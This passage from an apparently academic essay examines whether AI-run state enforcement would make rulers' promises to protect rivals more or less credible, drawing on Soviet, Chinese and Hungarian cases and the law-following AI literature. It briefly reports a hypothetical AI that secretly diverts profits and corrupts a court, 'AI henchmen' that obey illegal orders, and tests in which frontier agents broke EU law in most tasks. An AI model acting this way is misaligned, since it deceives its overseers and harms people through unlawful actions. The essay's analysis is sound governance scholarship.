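A regime can be secure even when its leaders are in danger from one another. When Stalin died in March 1953, the Communist Party's hold on the Soviet Union was about as firm as any government's has been, but his colleagues had good reason to fear one another. They arrested the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in June, and he was dead by the end of the year. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev defeated a group of leaders who had tried to remove him, including Vyacheslav Molotov and Georgy Malenkov. He sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador and Malenkov to Kazakhstan to run a power station. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 and gave him a pension.

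These men had obtained something close to political insurance without an independent court. The theory would explain this by their individual risk of losing office, which stayed high while the party's was negligible. Suppose each member of a permanent regime's ruling council has a 10 per cent chance of being purged each year, and so a 41 per cent chance over five years. With the original values for *L*, *q* and *c*, all of them would accept a rule that limited what the winners could do to the losers. But the milder treatment after 1953 has other possible explanations, including that Molotov and Malenkov were no longer dangerous.

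Such protection can disappear when one member becomes dominant. China's leaders were widely understood not to prosecute retired members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. In 2015, while Xi Jinping was concentrating power, a court sentenced a former member, Zhou Yongkang, to life in prison for corruption and other crimes.

AI-run enforcement would make such dominance easier. Beria's rivals needed army officers to arrest him, and in most regimes the leader's colleagues can bargain because they command troops, ministries or regions. If AI systems replaced the people they command and took orders from the leader alone, his colleagues would still want protection but would have nothing to bargain with. They would need to divide control before the systems were complete, for example by requiring several members of the ruling council to approve the arrest of any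 other member. Even if they succeeded, the check might protect only a dozen people, and the desire for insurance would give the council no reason to extend it to anyone else.

There is little evidence on how far insiders would push this remaining demand for limits on power. Davis measured the danger to whole regimes, so her results cannot show what frightened insiders do when the regime itself is secure.

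### Protecting a family after the ruler's death

Enforcement systems might keep a regime in place indefinitely, but its founder will still die. He may want to protect his family, friends and policies from an heir who inherits his powers. Mao Zedong's successors arrested his widow, Jiang Qing, within a month of his death in September 1976, and the party he had led still governs China. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev chose Kassym-Jomart Tokayev to succeed him as president in 2019. Three years later, under Tokayev, a court sentenced Nazarbayev's nephew to six years in prison for embezzlement.

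An ageing ruler therefore has a reason to limit his successor, but not himself, however safe the regime is. He can write rules that take effect only on his death, so *c* is close to zero and almost any protection that might work is worth adopting. The result would look more like Pinochet's appointed senators than an independent court with authority over the present government.

Rules to protect a founder's family after he is gone are hard to secure because the heir will control whatever enforces them. The founder could instruct the AI systems to protect his family whatever the heir ordered, but then the heir would not fully command the state. The founder might also prefer to leave the choice of heir open, since a named successor who could count on inheriting permanent power would gain from inheriting it sooner. If several candidates were uncertain of succeeding him, each would have some reason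 to want limits on the others, but they might not be able to arrange those limits while the founder was still watching them.

### Before anyone knows who will control the systems

Demand for insurance might be strongest just before anyone secures permanent rule, while several parties, companies or governments each have a realistic chance of controlling the AI systems that would secure it. The losers could be shut out for good, whereas a party that loses an ordinary election can try again in a few years.

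Suppose two rivals have even odds of winning, and the winner will govern permanently. Without an agreement, each expects a burden of 50 on the scale used above. If they could bind the winner to respect a neutral court, each would expect 35. Permanent rule prolongs both the burden of losing and the burden of being constrained, so it raises the stakes without changing the odds at which they would agree. Both still gain only if each side's chance of losing is between about 29 and 71 per cent, so a side that believed it was well ahead would refuse.

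A permanent winner would have no later defeat to fear, so the prospect of restraint in return would give it no reason to keep a bargain to limit its power. Demand for such limits is therefore greatest when promises to respect them are least believable, unless something other than the winner's self-interest can enforce those promises.

*Law-Following AI 3* (2022), an essay by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, considers this problem for agreements made before advanced AI and carried out afterwards. He imagines two leading AI companies that might agree to common safety measures and share the profits, so that neither has to race. Each has reason to fear that the other's AI will cheat. The AI might create a second agent that secretly earns money and pays it directly to the shareholders, so that the other company could not claim it. It might also corrupt the court hearing any dispute. If both companies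 could show that their AI systems would obey the law even when breaking it was profitable, each would have more reason to sign.

Rival parties could in principle make the same kind of bargain about power, though this is an inference, since O'Keefe's example concerns companies. They would have to inspect each other's systems before the contest was settled. A party that planned to break the agreement would want to hide something from the inspectors, and the party that expected to win would want to delay.

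### How AI could make promises to losers more credible

The same technology could thus have the opposite effect on rulers who might still lose office. Their protection is worth *psqL*, where *s* is the chance that a successor leaves it in place. If a court has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving, the incumbent in the illustration will accept it only when the incumbent's chance of losing office is above 50 per cent. If enforcement systems that no successor could switch off raised the court's chance of surviving to 95 per cent, the threshold would fall to about 30 per cent, and more incumbents would accept limits on their power.

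A firmer guarantee would also bind the incumbent more firmly. A government that creates an ordinary court may expect to ignore an occasional inconvenient ruling, which it could not do under the firmer guarantee. If this raised the incumbent's loss from being constrained from 20 to 30, the threshold would be about 39 per cent, still lower than with a court that would probably not survive.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe the kind of system this would need. They want AI agents in sensitive jobs, particularly in government, to be loyal to the people they work for but designed to refuse illegal orders. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are also loyal but would obey the law only when breaking it might hurt their masters. If a new president ordered the arrest of her predecessor without a lawful charge, a law-following agent would refuse, while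 a henchman would refuse only if the illegal arrest might hurt the new president.

They argue that obedience would have to be part of the design because an AI agent does not fear punishment. A police officer who makes an illegal arrest may later face a trial or a lawsuit, and fear of this restrains some officers. Automation with AI henchmen would therefore leave an ousted leader with less protection than she has today. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, few of whom disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. They also note that official immunity and the prospect of pardons already weaken punishment after the event.

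O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues say in a footnote that law-following AI could reduce the cost of enforcing contracts and treaties. They do not discuss political insurance, so extending this to promises between rivals for office is an inference. Like a neutral court, law-following AI would not protect a former minister who was guilty.

Present AI systems would make poor guarantors. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of leading models in realistic work tasks in which some possible actions would break European Union law. Compliance averaged 31 per cent. It rose to 44 per cent when the testers supplied the jurisdiction, the text of the law and examples of the breaches to avoid, and the best model reached 70 per cent. If a system had a 70 per cent chance of refusing each illegal order, independently of the others, it would refuse ten in a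 row less than 3 per cent of the time. A flagrantly illegal order to jail an opponent may be easier to recognise than a breach of a technical standard, and later models may do much better. But a politician deciding whether to risk prison would want evidence of near-perfect reliability, even in a crisis that nobody could rehearse.

### Who could change the law that the systems follow

Even an AI system that always follows the law protects those who lose office only as well as the law does. It can stop a successor from breaking the rules, but not from rewriting them if the successor has enough votes. In July 2026, Hungary's new majority lawfully amended the constitution to end the terms of officials whom Fidesz had chosen, and law-following systems would have carried out the amendment.

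Whoever interprets the law would have similar power. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider two ways for an AI agent to decide what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading, but it might reach conclusions so unorthodox that acting on them would unsettle the legal order. Or it could predict how a court would rule. In Bolivia, agents that followed the Constitutional Court would have accepted its 2017 decision that Evo Morales could run again, despite the constitution's clear term limit. In Poland, agents would have had to decide which of the disputed judges belonged to the Constitutional Tribunal before predicting its rulings.

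Using AI to enforce the law everywhere would also make control of the judges more valuable. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry that a single American trial judge might change how every law-following AI agent in the country behaved. They suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country. This would make it harder for a government to succeed by capturing one judge, but would help much less if the government had appointed most of them. They also ask whether requiring the use of law-following agents would conflict with the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the president's interpretation prevailed, the agents would follow it, even though they were meant to restrain the president.

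Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most current methods train AI systems to follow policies written by the companies that make them, or the preferences of individual users. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law applies to a system. Until somebody settles this, a party that relied on such systems for protection would depend partly on the company not changing its policies.

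AI systems would have no equivalent of a judge's fixed term and secure salary. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies the central innovation of the law-following AI proposal as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. That may be sensible for other reasons, but it means that a successor who owned the systems might retrain or replace them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention one technical answer, which is to build chips that run an agent only if a public or private body has certified it as law-following. The certifying body would then hold the power that the successor had lost, and a losing party would want to know who appointed its members. That party might ask for a foreign body, or for a rule that both main parties must consent to any change.

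Each added safeguard would also make honest corrections harder. If both parties had to consent, either could preserve a law that most voters had come to oppose, or block the repair of a fault that favoured it. A system that nobody could change would make the balance of power at its adoption permanent. That might suit two evenly matched parties who had bargained over every clause. But if Fidesz had put the rules it wrote alone in 2011 into enforcement systems that no later majority could alter, Tisza could have won the same election and been unable to change them.
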